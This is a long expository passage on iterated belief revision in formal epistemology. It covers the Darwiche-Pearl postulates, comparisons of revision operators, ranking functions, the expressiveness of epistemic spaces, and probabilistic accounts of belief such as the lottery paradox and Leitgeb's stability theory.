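| CR4 | α is true in v and false in w, and v is at least as plausible | v is still at least as plausible. |

Darwiche and Pearl proved that if an operator on belief states satisfies the modified AGM postulates, then it satisfies each of C1 to C4 exactly when its orders satisfy the condition with the same number. To see why for C2, take two worlds in which α is false, and let β be the sentence that is true in only those two. An agent that learns β will believe that the more plausible of the two is the actual world, or remain undecided if they are tied. Since β contradicts α, C2 requires the same response whether or not the agent learned α first. Learning α therefore cannot change the order of the two worlds.

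Together, the conditions let α-worlds (worlds where α is true) rise relative to the others but don't allow reordering within either group. They don't specify how far the α-worlds rise.

### Three operators, one starting point

The best-known operators differ in how far they raise the α-worlds. Natural revision, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible α-worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak introduced, places every α-world above every world in which α is false. Booth and Meyer's restrained revision also moves the most plausible α-worlds to the top, but then breaks ties among the remaining worlds in favor of α. All three satisfy C1 to C4, with natural revision changing the order as little as those postulates allow and lexicographic revision as much as they allow.

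Suppose the robot believes that the lamp is off and the door is shut. It finds an open door less plausible than a shut one, whatever the lamp is doing, and if the door is open it has no opinion about the lamp. It then learns that the lamp is on:

| Place in the order | Before the news | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible | off-shut | on-shut | on-shut | on-shut |
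| Second | on-shut | off-shut | off-shut | on-open |
| Third | on-open and off-open | on-open and off-open | on-open | off-shut |
| Fourth | | | off-open | off-open |

Under every operator the robot now believes that the lamp is on and the door is shut. The next report can bring out the differences:

| Next report | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is open | door open, no opinion on the lamp | lamp on, door open | lamp on, door open |
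| Not both p and q | lamp off, door shut | lamp off, door shut | lamp on, door open |

With natural revision, the robot drops its belief about the lamp when it learns that the door is open, although the two reports are compatible. Darwiche and Pearl criticize the operator with a similar example. We see an animal that looks like a bird, and as it comes closer we see it is red. An expert then tells us that it is not a bird. We should still believe it is red, but natural revision makes us drop that belief.

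Schwind and colleagues give an example in which the agent returns to a belief that the first report it received contradicted. The agent believes p and q, learns that exactly one of them is true, and concludes that q is false. When it then learns q, under natural revision it again believes both p and q. Under lexicographic revision, it gives up p instead and so believes both reports.

C1 to C4 allow natural revision, so they do not rule out such cases. Jin and Thielscher and, separately, Booth and Meyer therefore propose replacing C3 and C4 with a stronger postulate, which Jin and Thielscher call Independence. If learning β alone would not make the agent reject α, then an agent that learns α and then β must believe α. Learning only that the door was open would not have made the robot believe that the lamp was off, so the robot must still believe the report about the lamp. Restrained and lexicographic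 revision satisfy Independence.

The choice between lexicographic and restrained revision is harder. Booth and Meyer describe visitors to a wildlife park who see a red creature in the distance. A local tells them that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer, and they see that it is not a bird. Lexicographic revision keeps the local's claim, which is consistent with the latest observation, so the visitors conclude that the creature is not red. With restrained revision, they continue to believe that it is red and give up the local's claim.

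A murder case from Darwiche and Pearl supports the opposite choice. An investigator believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receives persuasive evidence first against John and later against Mary. With restrained revision, the investigator concludes that Mary did it alone. Darwiche and Pearl think the sensible conclusion is that both were involved, and lexicographic revision gives that result.

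In both cases, the last two reports are logically compatible but cannot both be true if the original belief is. Our judgment seems to depend on how much we trust the original belief compared with the first report. The visitors saw the color for themselves, while the investigator only presumed that there was a single killer. Neither operator takes this into account, and Booth and Meyer suggest choosing an operator to suit the context.

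Meng, Long and colleagues (2025), in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, see this freedom as a practical danger. Several software agents managing a city's traffic, for example, need to stay in agreement as they receive the same evidence, but the postulates allow them to diverge. The paper's framework ranks sets of worlds instead of single worlds, and its postulates determine a unique result for each belief state and piece of evidence. This guarantees agreement only if the agents start in the same belief state.

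### Keeping belief sets and forgetting

Freund and Lehmann respond to the inconsistency in the opposite way, by keeping belief sets and weakening C2. Under their additional postulate, K∗9, if two belief sets both conflict with the news, revising either of them by it gives the same result. Formally, if ¬φ is in both K and K′, then K ∗ φ = K′ ∗ φ.

To revise in this way, the agent needs default assumptions about what is normally the case. These amount to a plausibility order that never changes. If the news is consistent with its beliefs, the agent adds it to them as usual. If the news conflicts with them, the agent forgets its old beliefs and adopts the news together with whatever normally goes with it.

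Suppose someone believes that it is raining in both Paris and Orléans, and then learns that the sky over Paris is cloudless. If she assumes by default that Orléans is dry whenever Paris is cloudless, she concludes that it is raining in neither city. With amnesic revision, she would have no opinion about Orléans.

K∗9 is consistent with the AGM postulates and, together with them, implies C1, C3 and C4. It also implies C2 when the second report already conflicts with the agent's original beliefs. In the example with three worlds, both agents under K∗9 adopt whichever of w2 and w3 their default order favors, or remain undecided if it ranks the two equally, so at least one of them fails to recover its original belief.

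Freund and Lehmann expect readers to dislike K∗9 at first, because it makes the old beliefs irrelevant whenever new information conflicts with them. They reply that default assumptions are, and should be, more stable than beliefs. A physicist who revises a theory after an experiment does not usually revise her scientific method too. They also prove that K∗9 places no new restriction on how an agent revises any single belief set, so it only restricts how the agent's revisions of different belief sets relate to each other.

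But they grant that default assumptions must come from evidence, through a slower process that their paper leaves aside. K∗9 therefore suits an agent that has good defaults and seldom has to correct itself. It works poorly for an agent that has gathered many unrelated facts, because correcting one of them would erase every other fact that the agent's defaults do not support.

### The party guests

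C2 can also make an agent forget too much. In Delgrande and Jin's example, you have no idea who went to a party. A reliable source tells you that Alice and Bob both went, and later you learn that Alice did not. It seems you should still believe that Bob went.

Suppose you first learn that Alice and Bob both went, and then that Alice did not go. The second report contradicts the first, so by C2 you must end up with the beliefs you would have had if you had learned only the second, which include no opinion about Bob. Likewise, if an agent starts with no opinions, learns a trillion facts as one long conjunction, and later learns that one of them is false, it loses all the others.

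Delgrande and Jin nevertheless defend C2. They find CR2 as reasonable as CR1, which many critics of C2 accept. They argue that if learning α gives an agent no reason to reorder the worlds in which α is true, it also gives no reason to reorder those in which α is false. It is also sometimes right to give up the belief about Bob. If one person told you about both guests and was wrong about Alice, you may have good reason to distrust everything that person said.

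In their view the example shows that revision needs a way to distinguish one piece of information from two. They let an agent revise by a set of sentences, so that learning {a, b} differs from learning {a ∧ b}. Both give the same belief set but different belief states. If all four worlds are equally plausible at the start, the resulting orders could be:

| Place in the order | After learning {a ∧ b} | After learning {a, b} |
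|---|---|---|
| Most plausible | both went | both went |
| Second | only Alice, only Bob, neither | only Alice, only Bob |
| Third | | neither went |

After learning that Alice did not go, an agent with the order on the left has no opinion about Bob, but an agent with the order on the right still believes that he went.

Suppose that, in the original framework, you learn from separate reports that Bob went, then that Alice went, and finally that Alice did not. Under C2, the last report cancels only the one about Alice, so you still believe that Bob went. This supports the diagnosis that the loss in the party example comes from packing two independent facts into one sentence. However, the remedy requires someone to decide how to divide each message into separate pieces of information, and logic alone cannot determine this.

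### Beliefs about unrelated matters

In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed a postulate to protect beliefs unrelated to the news. If an agent's beliefs divide into two parts that share no basic facts, and the news concerns only facts from one part, the other part must stay as it is. For example, if the robot believes that the lamp is on and the door is shut, learning that the lamp is off must not change its belief about the door.

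Parikh's postulate is consistent with AGM, but Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki prove in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* that, given AGM, the postulate conflicts with each of C1 to C4. Their proof uses a language with three basic facts. Aravanis and colleagues extend the result to other finite languages, and their argument works even for the robot's two facts.

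To see the conflict with C2, suppose the robot believes that the lamp is on and the door is shut. It learns that the lamp is off and the door is shut, and then that the door is open. Parikh's postulate requires it to keep its current belief that the lamp is off. But the last report contradicts the one before, so C2 requires the robot to end up with the beliefs it would have if it had heard only that the door is open. In that case, by Parikh's postulate, it would still believe that the lamp is on.

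This is the party problem again. The robot can keep its belief that the lamp is off if it treats the report about the lamp and the door as two pieces of information, as Delgrande and Jin suggest.

Parikh's postulate conflicts with C1 in a different way. Suppose a robot has order A from earlier, which ranks on-shut first, then on-open, off-shut and off-open. It learns that p and q are not both true and concludes that the door is open. Then it learns that the lamp is off. This implies the first report, so C1 requires the robot to believe what it would have believed after learning only that the lamp is off, which is that the door is shut. Parikh's postulate requires it to keep believing that the door is open. If the first report is instead that exactly one of p and q is true, the same sequence makes the postulate conflict with C3 and C4.

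Peppas and colleagues hold that neither relevance nor repeated revision can be given up, and that the formal models may need a major overhaul. In the C1 example, though, Parikh's postulate seems too strong. The robot inferred that the door was open only because it believed that the lamp was on. Once it learns that the lamp is off, it has no reason to think the door is open. Under the postulate it must keep that belief anyway, because relevance depends on whether the beliefs in the belief set share any basic facts. The result is the same for a robot that has seen the open door. A better test of relevance would use the belief state, which can differ between the two robots.

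Aravanis and colleagues show that C1 to C4 exclude a family of intuitive operators that satisfy Parikh's postulate, including Dalal's operator, which ranks worlds by how many basic facts separate them from the agent's beliefs. Parikh's postulate also rules out Independence, the condition that Jin and Thielscher added to protect earlier reports.

### When one report is evidence against another

In *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, Booth and Chandler criticize natural, restrained and lexicographic revision rather than C1 to C4. In their example, you believe that neither Pam nor Sam will go to a party, because it is far out of town. In one version, you also believe that they dislike each other and avoid parties the other attends. In another, you believe that they have never met.

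You would respond to any single report about Pam and Sam in the same way in both versions. If you learned that Pam was going, you would still expect Sam to stay at home, since the party would be no closer to town. The same holds with the names reversed. If you learned that at least one of them was going, you could not tell which.

Suppose you learn that Pam is going and then that Sam is. If they have never met, you should believe that both are going. If they dislike each other and you are sure enough of it, you may reasonably conclude that Pam has changed her plans. Their dislike makes Sam's attendance evidence against Pam's, but how you would respond to a single report does not show this.

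None of the three operators gives the right answer in both versions. The world where neither goes is the most plausible, the worlds where only one goes are tied for second, and the world where both go is last. Natural and restrained revision therefore lead you to believe that only Sam is going, which fits the version where they dislike each other. Lexicographic revision leads you to believe that both are going, which fits the version where they have never met. Either conclusion is consistent with C1 to C4.

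A defender of plausibility orders could reply that the agent's language is too limited. If it included the sentence "Pam and Sam dislike each other", the full orders in the two versions would differ, and some rule for revising orders might then give the right answer in each. The three standard operators would still fail, because the belief about Pam they produce depends only on how the agent would respond to single reports about Pam and Sam. Booth and Chandler accept that this reply may work for agents with a rich enough vocabulary. But an agent whose language covers only whether Pam and Sam will attend could also differ in whether it treats one's attendance as evidence against the other's. Booth and Chandler find it unattractive to represent some agents by an order and others by something richer, and conclude that a belief state must contain more than a plausibility order.

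## How many belief states share one belief set

Thirteen plausibility orders, including A and B, give the robot the belief set Cn(p ∧ q). Each has on-shut alone at the top and the other three worlds below it. Those three can be arranged in six ways without ties, six ways with exactly two tied, and one way with all three tied.

The count for any other belief set works the same way. It depends only on how many worlds are at the top, because the rest can come in any arrangement:

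| Worlds at the top | Example of what the robot believes | Belief sets of this kind | Orders behind each | Orders in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the lamp is on and the door is shut | 4 | 13 | 52 |
| 2 | the lamp is on | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | p or q or both | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | only tautologies | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So 75 plausibility orders fall onto 15 consistent belief sets.

Schwind and colleagues give a formula for any number of facts in their 2026 paper. With n facts and k worlds at the top, m = 2^n − k worlds remain. If m is at least 1, the number of orders is

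Σ (L = 1 to m) Σ (j = 0 to L) (−1)^(L−j) · C(L, j) · j^m,

where L is the number of levels below the top and C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from L. There are L^m ways to assign m worlds to L levels, but some of them leave a level empty. The inner sum removes those. It subtracts the assignments that miss a given level, adds back the ones it has subtracted twice, and so on. For m = 3, this gives 1 arrangement on one level, 2^3 − 2 = 6 on two levels and 3^3 − 3·2^3 + 3 = 6 on three, which again makes thirteen.

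The number of orders that share a belief set grows quickly with the number of facts. With three facts there are eight worlds, and 47,293 orders share each belief set that has a single world. With four facts, about 230 trillion orders share each such belief set.

For an agent with an opinion on everything, Bel discards more binary digits than it keeps, and the ratio of discarded to kept digits grows with the number of facts. A belief set over n facts takes 2^n digits, one per world, to mark which worlds are at the top. With three facts that is 8 digits, and picking out one of the 47,293 orders takes another 16. With four facts the figures are 16 and 48.

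### When two states count as one

Schwind and colleagues define the degree of an epistemic space as the function that maps each belief set to the number of belief states in the space that have it. For two facts, the column 13, 3, 1, 1 in the table lists the values of this function for the space of plausibility orders.

Attaching a useless label to each state, such as a color that never affects what the agent believes, would inflate a degree. To avoid this, we can count two states as different only if they can lead to different beliefs. Two states are strongly equivalent under a revision operator if they give the same belief set now and after every finite sequence of reports. Merging all strongly equivalent states produces the smallest space on which the operator can work. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, this reduces nine states to five.

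Under natural, restrained and lexicographic revision, any two different plausibility orders count as different belief states, because there is always a single report after which they give different belief sets. Under amnesic revision, all thirteen orders that give the belief set Cn(p ∧ q) count as one state, because the agent's response to a report depends only on the report and its current belief set.

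### A minimum that no operator can avoid

The count of thirteen relies on representing belief states by orders, but any agent that satisfies the AGM postulates and C2 must have several belief states with the same belief set, however those states are represented.

Suppose we tell the robot first that the actual world is off-open, then that it is off-shut, then on-open, and finally on-shut. Each report puts its own world alone at the top. By CR2, the condition on orders that corresponds to C2, the worlds that a report excludes keep their order among themselves. The robot therefore ends up with order A, whatever state it started in. If we swap the two middle reports, it ends up with order B. The first three reports can come in six sequences, and each produces a different order with on-shut at the top. The robot must therefore have at least six belief states with the belief set Cn(p ∧ q).

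With n facts, the same argument gives a minimum of (2^n − 1)! states for each belief set that has a single world, or 5,040 states for three facts. Schwind and colleagues prove that this minimum is exact and that the smallest space on which any operator can satisfy AGM and C1 to C4 is the space of linear orders. Linear orders allow no ties, so an agent confined to them always believes either a statement or its negation.

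Most agents also need ties, because they start out with no opinions. Suppose the robot starts with all four worlds tied. It is told that exactly one of p and q is true, and then that the actual world is on-shut. Its order is now on-shut first, then on-open and off-shut tied, then off-open. Reports of this kind can produce all 75 orders, so an agent that starts without opinions needs all thirteen orders that give the belief set Cn(p ∧ q). It may also need information that an order doesn't contain.

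### Ranking functions and conditionalization

Unlike an order, a ranking function can leave ranks unused, so two worlds next to each other in the order can be one rank apart or fifty. At least one world must have rank 0, and the agent believes whatever is true in every world at that rank. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true.

Spohn's rule for changing a ranking function, conditionalization, takes a sentence φ and a number x, which is the firmness with which the agent is to believe φ:

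- If φ is true in a world, the world's new rank is its old rank minus the rank of φ.
- If φ is false in a world, the world's new rank is its old rank minus the rank of ¬φ, plus x.

The φ-worlds shift down together until the best of them is at 0, and the other worlds shift together until the best of them is at x. Distances within each group stay the same.

Suppose the robot has the ranking from the earlier example with the sensors, and a report that the lamp is off reaches it:

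| World | Before the news | After, with firmness 1 | After, with firmness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on-shut | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| off-shut | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on-open | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| off-open | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the robot now believes that the lamp is off and the door is shut. If it then learns that this combination is wrong, its new beliefs depend on the firmness. With firmness 1, it goes back to believing that the lamp is on and the door is shut. With firmness 3, it still believes that the lamp is off and concludes that the door is open.

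Conditionalization covers more than revision. If the agent already believes φ with firmness 5, conditionalizing on φ with firmness 1 makes it less sure of φ, and doing so with firmness 0 makes it give φ up. Aravanis and colleagues note that Darwiche and Pearl showed that conditionalization satisfies C1 to C4 in the main case, where the news contradicts what the agent believes and the firmness is positive.

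### One order, two rankings

A plausibility order is itself a lossy summary of a ranking function, since it records which worlds are more plausible but not by how much. In their 2022 paper, Schwind and colleagues show that the lost information can affect later beliefs. Their operator needs no separate firmness. The most plausible worlds in which the news is true go to rank 0, the other worlds in which it is true keep their ranks, and every world in which it is false goes up by one. (The paper writes this operator as •+. The 2026 paper uses the same symbol for a different operator, under which an agent need not believe the news.)

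Suppose two robots both believe that the lamp is off and the door is open, and both then learn that the lamp is on:

| World | First robot: before | First robot: after | Second robot: before | Second robot: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off-open | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| off-shut | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| on-open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| on-shut | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Both robots start with the same order: off-open, then off-shut and on-open tied, then on-shut. After hearing the same news, both believe that the lamp is on and the door is open. Both then learn that the door is shut. The first robot now has off-shut and on-shut tied at rank 2, so it has no opinion about the lamp. The second has off-shut at 2 and on-shut at 4, so it believes that the lamp is off.

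The second robot's ranks also record how close it is to changing its mind. Suppose it hears several times that the lamp is on before it hears that the door is shut. Each repetition moves off-shut up by one and leaves on-shut at 4. After one or two reports about the lamp, learning that the door is shut makes the robot believe that the lamp is off. After three it is undecided, and after four it believes that the lamp is on. Its order is the same after the second report as after the first, although the second brings it one report closer to changing its mind. Under natural, restrained and lexicographic revision, hearing the same report twice in a row has the same effect as hearing it once.

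Schwind and colleagues prove that, for their operator, adding facts to the robot's language cannot recover the lost information, even though it gives the language more orders. We can place on-shut as far away as we like, and the farther away it is, the more reports it takes to reach the tie. Infinitely many rankings therefore behave differently from one another, but any language with finitely many facts has only finitely many orders.

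Aravanis and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with only a few states. Their agent learns ¬a, then a, then ¬a again. After the first two reports it is back to the order it started with, but the second ¬a produces a different order than the first ¬a did. Each step satisfies C1 to C4. No function from an order and a report to a new order can describe this agent, because it would have to return two different orders for the same input.

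Some operators on ranking functions ignore the gaps between ranks. One version of natural revision moves the most plausible worlds in which the news is true to rank 0 and raises all the others by one. Under this operator, two rankings with the same order are strongly equivalent, so the extra numbers are a redundant label of the kind described above.

### When no list of states is long enough

A set is countable if we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. With finitely many facts, there are countably many ranking functions. In 2022 Schwind and colleagues proved that no countable space of belief states, including the space of ranking functions, is rich enough to represent every revision operator that satisfies AGM and C1 to C4.

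Their proof uses an operator that switches between natural and lexicographic revision. A belief state is a plausibility order plus an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose the robot has order A and learns that the door is shut, which it already believes. If the next digit in its sequence is 0, the robot uses natural revision, which keeps order A. If the digit is 1, it uses lexicographic revision, which turns order A into order B. Either way, it then deletes the digit. In every other situation, it uses natural revision and leaves the sequence unchanged. Both kinds of revision satisfy C1 to C4, so the combined operator does too.

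An observer can now learn the digit by telling the robot that exactly one of p and q is true. With order A the robot will believe that the lamp is on, and with order B that it is off. The four reports from the earlier argument then restore order A, so the observer can go on to the next digit. If two robots have sequences that differ anywhere, some finite series of reports will lead them to different beliefs, so no two of these states are strongly equivalent. There are uncountably many of them, because Cantor proved that the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are uncountable.

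In this example each digit is an instruction for one future revision. The 2026 paper proves that orders with an infinite binary sequence are enough for every operator, including operators that violate all the postulates. This is because a belief state can be treated as a table that gives the agent's belief set after each finite series of reports. There are countably many such series, and with finitely many facts each entry takes a few binary digits, so the whole table fits into one infinite binary sequence. An operator can then use the sequence to look up how the agent would respond to any series of reports.

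### Agents that start with no opinions

The 2022 paper also gives a condition under which ranking functions are enough for every operator that satisfies AGM and C1 to C4. The condition is that the agent believes only tautologies in exactly one state and can reach every other state from there through finitely many revisions.

Konieczny (2023), in *On Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Revision*, calls this a very natural assumption. It also fits existing practice. According to *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021), studies of the practical use of revision start with an order in which all worlds are tied and then refine it. Konieczny adds that several operators build ranking functions from such a start without anyone supplying numbers. One such operator is the one that moved the second robot's worlds up one rank per report.

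The assumption helps because there are only countably many finite series of reports, so the agent can reach only countably many states. The proof assigns each of these states a number, then gives state i a ranking function with the right order, in which the least plausible worlds have rank i plus the number of worlds. For example, if the robot's seventh state has order A, its ranks are 0, 1, 2 and 11.

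Schwind and colleagues conclude that orders fall short because they lack the numerical information in ranking functions. They are right about quantity, since there are enough ranking functions to represent all the states. But in this proof the rank 11 is a serial number and does not measure how implausible it is that the lamp is off and the door is open. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent needs degrees of disbelief in Spohn's sense.

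Allowing only one state without opinions also limits what an encoding can represent. An agent might lose all its opinions after a long series of conflicting reports, yet be slower to change its mind than it was at the start. Ranking functions cannot represent this difference, because the only one without opinions puts every world at 0. Rational rankings can represent it. They give each world any whole number or fraction, positive or negative, and the agent believes what is true in all the worlds with the highest number. Since no world has to be at 0, a ranking with every world at 1 and a ranking with every world at 5 are different states without opinions.

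### Five spaces compared

The 2026 paper puts these spaces in a single hierarchy. Schwind and colleagues call one space more expressive than another if every operator on the second has an equivalent on the first. They prove that, for spaces with no more states than there are real numbers, degree settles the matter. A space can do everything another can if and only if it has at least as many states behind every belief set. For the robot's two facts, the degrees are:

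| Space | One world at the top | Two worlds | Three worlds | All four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear orders | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plausibility orders | 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking functions | countably infinite | countably infinite | countably infinite | 1 |
| Rational rankings | countably infinite | countably infinite | countably infinite | countably infinite |
| Orders with a binary sequence | as many as the real numbers | as many as the real numbers | as many as the real numbers | as many as the real numbers |

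Each space is strictly more expressive than the one above it. Whole-number rankings are as expressive as rational rankings if no world has to be at 0, because the degree is then the same. Fractions are still convenient because they let an operator place a world between two others without moving either.

The hierarchy bounds the number of belief states that can share an opinionated belief set such as Cn(p ∧ q). If an agent satisfies AGM and C1 to C4, and equivalent reports always have the same effect on it, there are at least six such states and at most as many as there are real numbers. If the agent can also reach all its states from a single state without opinions, there are at least thirteen and at most countably infinitely many. The same bounds hold for a broader class of operators, under which a report becomes more plausible but the agent need not believe it at once.

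### Do orders suffice in practice?

The top of the hierarchy has little practical importance. An agent that starts in a particular state, with or without opinions, can reach only countably many others through finite series of reports, so rational rankings are enough, by the theorem on degree. The uncountable case arises only if we want one space to cover every state an agent might have started in.

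The choice between orders and ranking functions is more practical. Much of the literature uses only orders. *Iterated belief revision* (2025), for example, compares revision operators by how they rearrange an order. Schwind and colleagues accept that orders are enough for many applications, but they object to treating them as the general form of a belief state. As an example of this, they cite *Belief Revision with General Epistemic States*, which says that Darwiche and Pearl established a one-to-one match between belief states and orders.

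The disagreement is largely about definitions. That paper defines a belief state as containing only beliefs and conditional beliefs. These determine how the agent will respond to the next report, which is exactly what an order captures. They determine how it will respond to the report after next only if the agent also has a fixed rule for turning one order into another. According to *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018), describing revision as a change from one order to another is appropriate only to the extent that belief states can be identified with orders.

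Orders are therefore a reasonable choice if the agent always revises by the same rule and repeated reports should not add up. They are a poor choice if evidence should accumulate, for example if three sensor readings should count for more than one. An agent can accumulate some evidence by moving worlds up or down an order one level at a time, but with a fixed number of worlds it soon runs out of levels.

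Ranking functions pose their own difficulty because the gaps between ranks have meaning only relative to the weight of the evidence. *Total Preorders vs. Ranking Functions under Belief Revision* (Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) compares a ranking with one in which every rank is doubled. In the robot example, suppose on-shut has rank 0, off-open 1, off-shut 2 and on-open 3. If the robot conditionalizes on the lamp being off with firmness 1, on-shut and off-shut tie at rank 1. In the doubled ranking, they tie if the firmness is 2. If it is 3, on-shut becomes less plausible than off-shut, so the order no longer matches that of the original ranking revised with firmness 1.

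Doubling the ranks is thus a harmless change of unit only if the firmness doubles too. Kern-Isberner and colleagues prove this for a family of operators that can revise by sets of conditional beliefs, and show that C1 to C4 do not guarantee it. A designer who turns an order into a ranking function has to choose the gaps between ranks, and the choice can affect the agent's later beliefs. In *Equivalence and Splitting Techniques for Ranking Functions*, Hahn says it is an open question which ranking should represent a given order, and whether unused ranks offer any advantage over orders.

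Sauerwald and Beierle (2022) prove in *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* that revision of ranking functions over just two facts can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. The rank of one world represents the machine's internal state, and the rank of another encodes the contents of its tape as a single number. The agent receives the same five reports repeatedly, and its beliefs show when the computation has finished. The operator satisfies AGM and C1 to C4, which restrict how the order of the worlds may change but not how large the gaps between ranks may become. If the agent stored only the order, it would have just 75 possible states, too few to simulate every Turing machine. Since no general procedure can decide whether a Turing machine will ever stop, none can decide for every such agent whether it will ever come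 to hold a particular belief.

Even an order takes a lot of space to store when there are many worlds. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2023) compares four ways to store one: as a full list, as one sentence for each level, as a history of natural revisions that would produce it, or as a history of lexicographic revisions that would produce it. All four can represent every order. Histories of lexicographic revisions are the most compact, because the other three convert into them without growing much, while converting them into the other forms can make them far longer.

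If the robot starts with all worlds tied, lexicographic revision by q and then by p produces order A, and revision by p and then by q produces order B. The robot can store either order as a list of these two sentences, and the two lists differ only in sequence. The list can become long as reports come in, so *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) studies when an agent can delete a past revision without changing the resulting order.

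An order sometimes contains too much information. *Belief Revision with General Epistemic States* gives an example from July 8, 2014, when Argentina, Brazil and Germany could all still win the soccer World Cup. A fan might think that Argentina and Brazil together had a better chance than Germany, but that neither did alone. No plausibility order can represent this. If Argentina or Brazil wins in all of the most plausible worlds, then at least one of them wins in a world that is more plausible than any in which Germany wins. The fan's opinion is still coherent in terms of probability, for example if the chances are 30 percent for Argentina, 30 percent for Brazil and 40 percent for Germany.

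## From probabilities to beliefs, and what the step drops

A probability distribution gives each world a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the total for the worlds in which it is true. When the numbers measure how strongly an agent believes things, philosophers call them credences. Suppose the robot has these:

| World | Credence |
|---|---|
| on-shut | 0.45 |
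| on-open | 0.35 |
| off-shut | 0.12 |
| off-open | 0.08 |

Its credence that the lamp is on is 0.80, and its credence that the door is shut is 0.57.

The standard way to revise a distribution is conditioning. An agent that learns E sets the probability of every world where E is false to 0 and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. Its new credence in X is P(X | E) = P(X ∧ E) / P(E). If the robot learns that the door is open, its credence that the lamp is on becomes 0.35/0.43, or about 0.81. Scaling doesn't change the odds between the remaining worlds.

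A distribution therefore determines how the agent will respond to any series of reports it considers possible, which makes it a good candidate for a belief state. But it doesn't come with a rule like Bel. The robot is 80 percent confident that the lamp is on, and we still have to decide whether it believes this.

### The threshold rule

Under the strictest rule, an agent believes only what has probability 1. Lin and Kelly (2012) point out in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* that this leaves a theory of belief with little to describe. The more liberal threshold rule, or Lockean thesis, sets a number t below 1 and has the agent believe exactly the propositions in which its credence is at least t. With t = 0.75, the robot believes that the lamp is on and has no opinion about the door.

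The rule can fail when we combine beliefs. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.92 that the lamp is on and 0.92 that the door is shut, and treats the two as independent. With a threshold of 0.9, it believes each. Its credence that both are true is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, so it doesn't believe the conjunction. Its beliefs are therefore not closed under consequence and do not form a belief set.

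Adding the missing logical consequences to these belief sets by hand can make them contradictory, as Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 shows. In Lin and Kelly's small version, a fair lottery has three tickets, one of which will win, and the threshold for belief is 2/3. Each ticket has a 2/3 chance of losing, so the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. The agent is also certain that one will win, so its beliefs can't all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't prevent the problem, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction. For a threshold t below 1, more than 1/(1 − t) tickets are always enough, so 101 tickets are enough for a threshold of 0.99.

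David Makinson, one of the founders of AGM, described the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book but admits in the preface that it surely contains a mistake. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, and her credence in each is 0.99. Her credence that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so her credence that at least one is false is about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9 for belief, she believes every claim and also believes that at least one of them is false.

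One could avoid the lottery paradox by denying that anyone should believe, from statistics alone, that a ticket will lose. That reply is much less attractive for the preface paradox, because the author has good evidence for each claim and would have to stop believing her own book. Some philosophers therefore give up the requirement that beliefs be consistent. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, argues that rational beliefs need not be consistent, and Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, also consider consistency and closure too demanding as universal requirements.

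Even someone who accepts inconsistent beliefs faces a different problem, which Lin and Kelly found by asking what happens when an agent learns something new. In an unfair lottery, ticket 1 wins with probability 1/2 and tickets 2 and 3 with probability 1/4 each. With a threshold of 3/4, the agent believes that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and concludes that ticket 1 will win. Then it learns that ticket 3 has been withdrawn, which raises the probability that ticket 1 will win to 2/3. But the probability that ticket 2 will lose falls to 2/3, which is below the threshold, so the agent drops that belief and, with it, the belief that ticket 1 will win.

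Setting different thresholds for different propositions can prevent this, but then the agent may fail to reason by cases. It would believe that ticket 2 loses whether it learned that ticket 3 wins or that ticket 3 loses, yet it doesn't believe that ticket 2 loses now. Lin and Kelly prove that with three or more tickets, every combination of thresholds below 1 produces at least one of these faults.

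### Beliefs that compatible news cannot overturn

*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb, 2014) keeps both high probability and closure by requiring the agent's strongest belief to be stable, which takes more than a high current probability. A proposition X is stable if P(X | Y) is above 1/2 for every Y that is compatible with X and has positive probability. (The theory also allows thresholds higher than 1/2.) The agent believes everything that follows from its strongest belief.

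There is a quick test. The worst news for X leaves just one of the worlds in X, namely the least probable, together with all the worlds outside X. So X is stable if its least probable world is more probable than all the worlds outside X put together. A stable set must therefore contain the most probable worlds, and for the robot only four sets need checking:

| Set of worlds | Least probable member | Total outside | Stable? |
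|---|---|---|---|
| on-shut | 0.45 | 0.55 | no |
| on-shut, on-open | 0.35 | 0.20 | yes |
| on-shut, on-open, off-shut | 0.12 | 0.08 | yes |
| all four | 0.08 | 0 | yes |

The smallest stable set contains the two worlds in which the lamp is on. If the robot takes this set as its strongest belief, it believes that the lamp is on and suspends judgment about the door. Of all the news compatible with this belief, learning that on-shut is not the actual world would most lower the robot's credence that the lamp is on, but only to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64.

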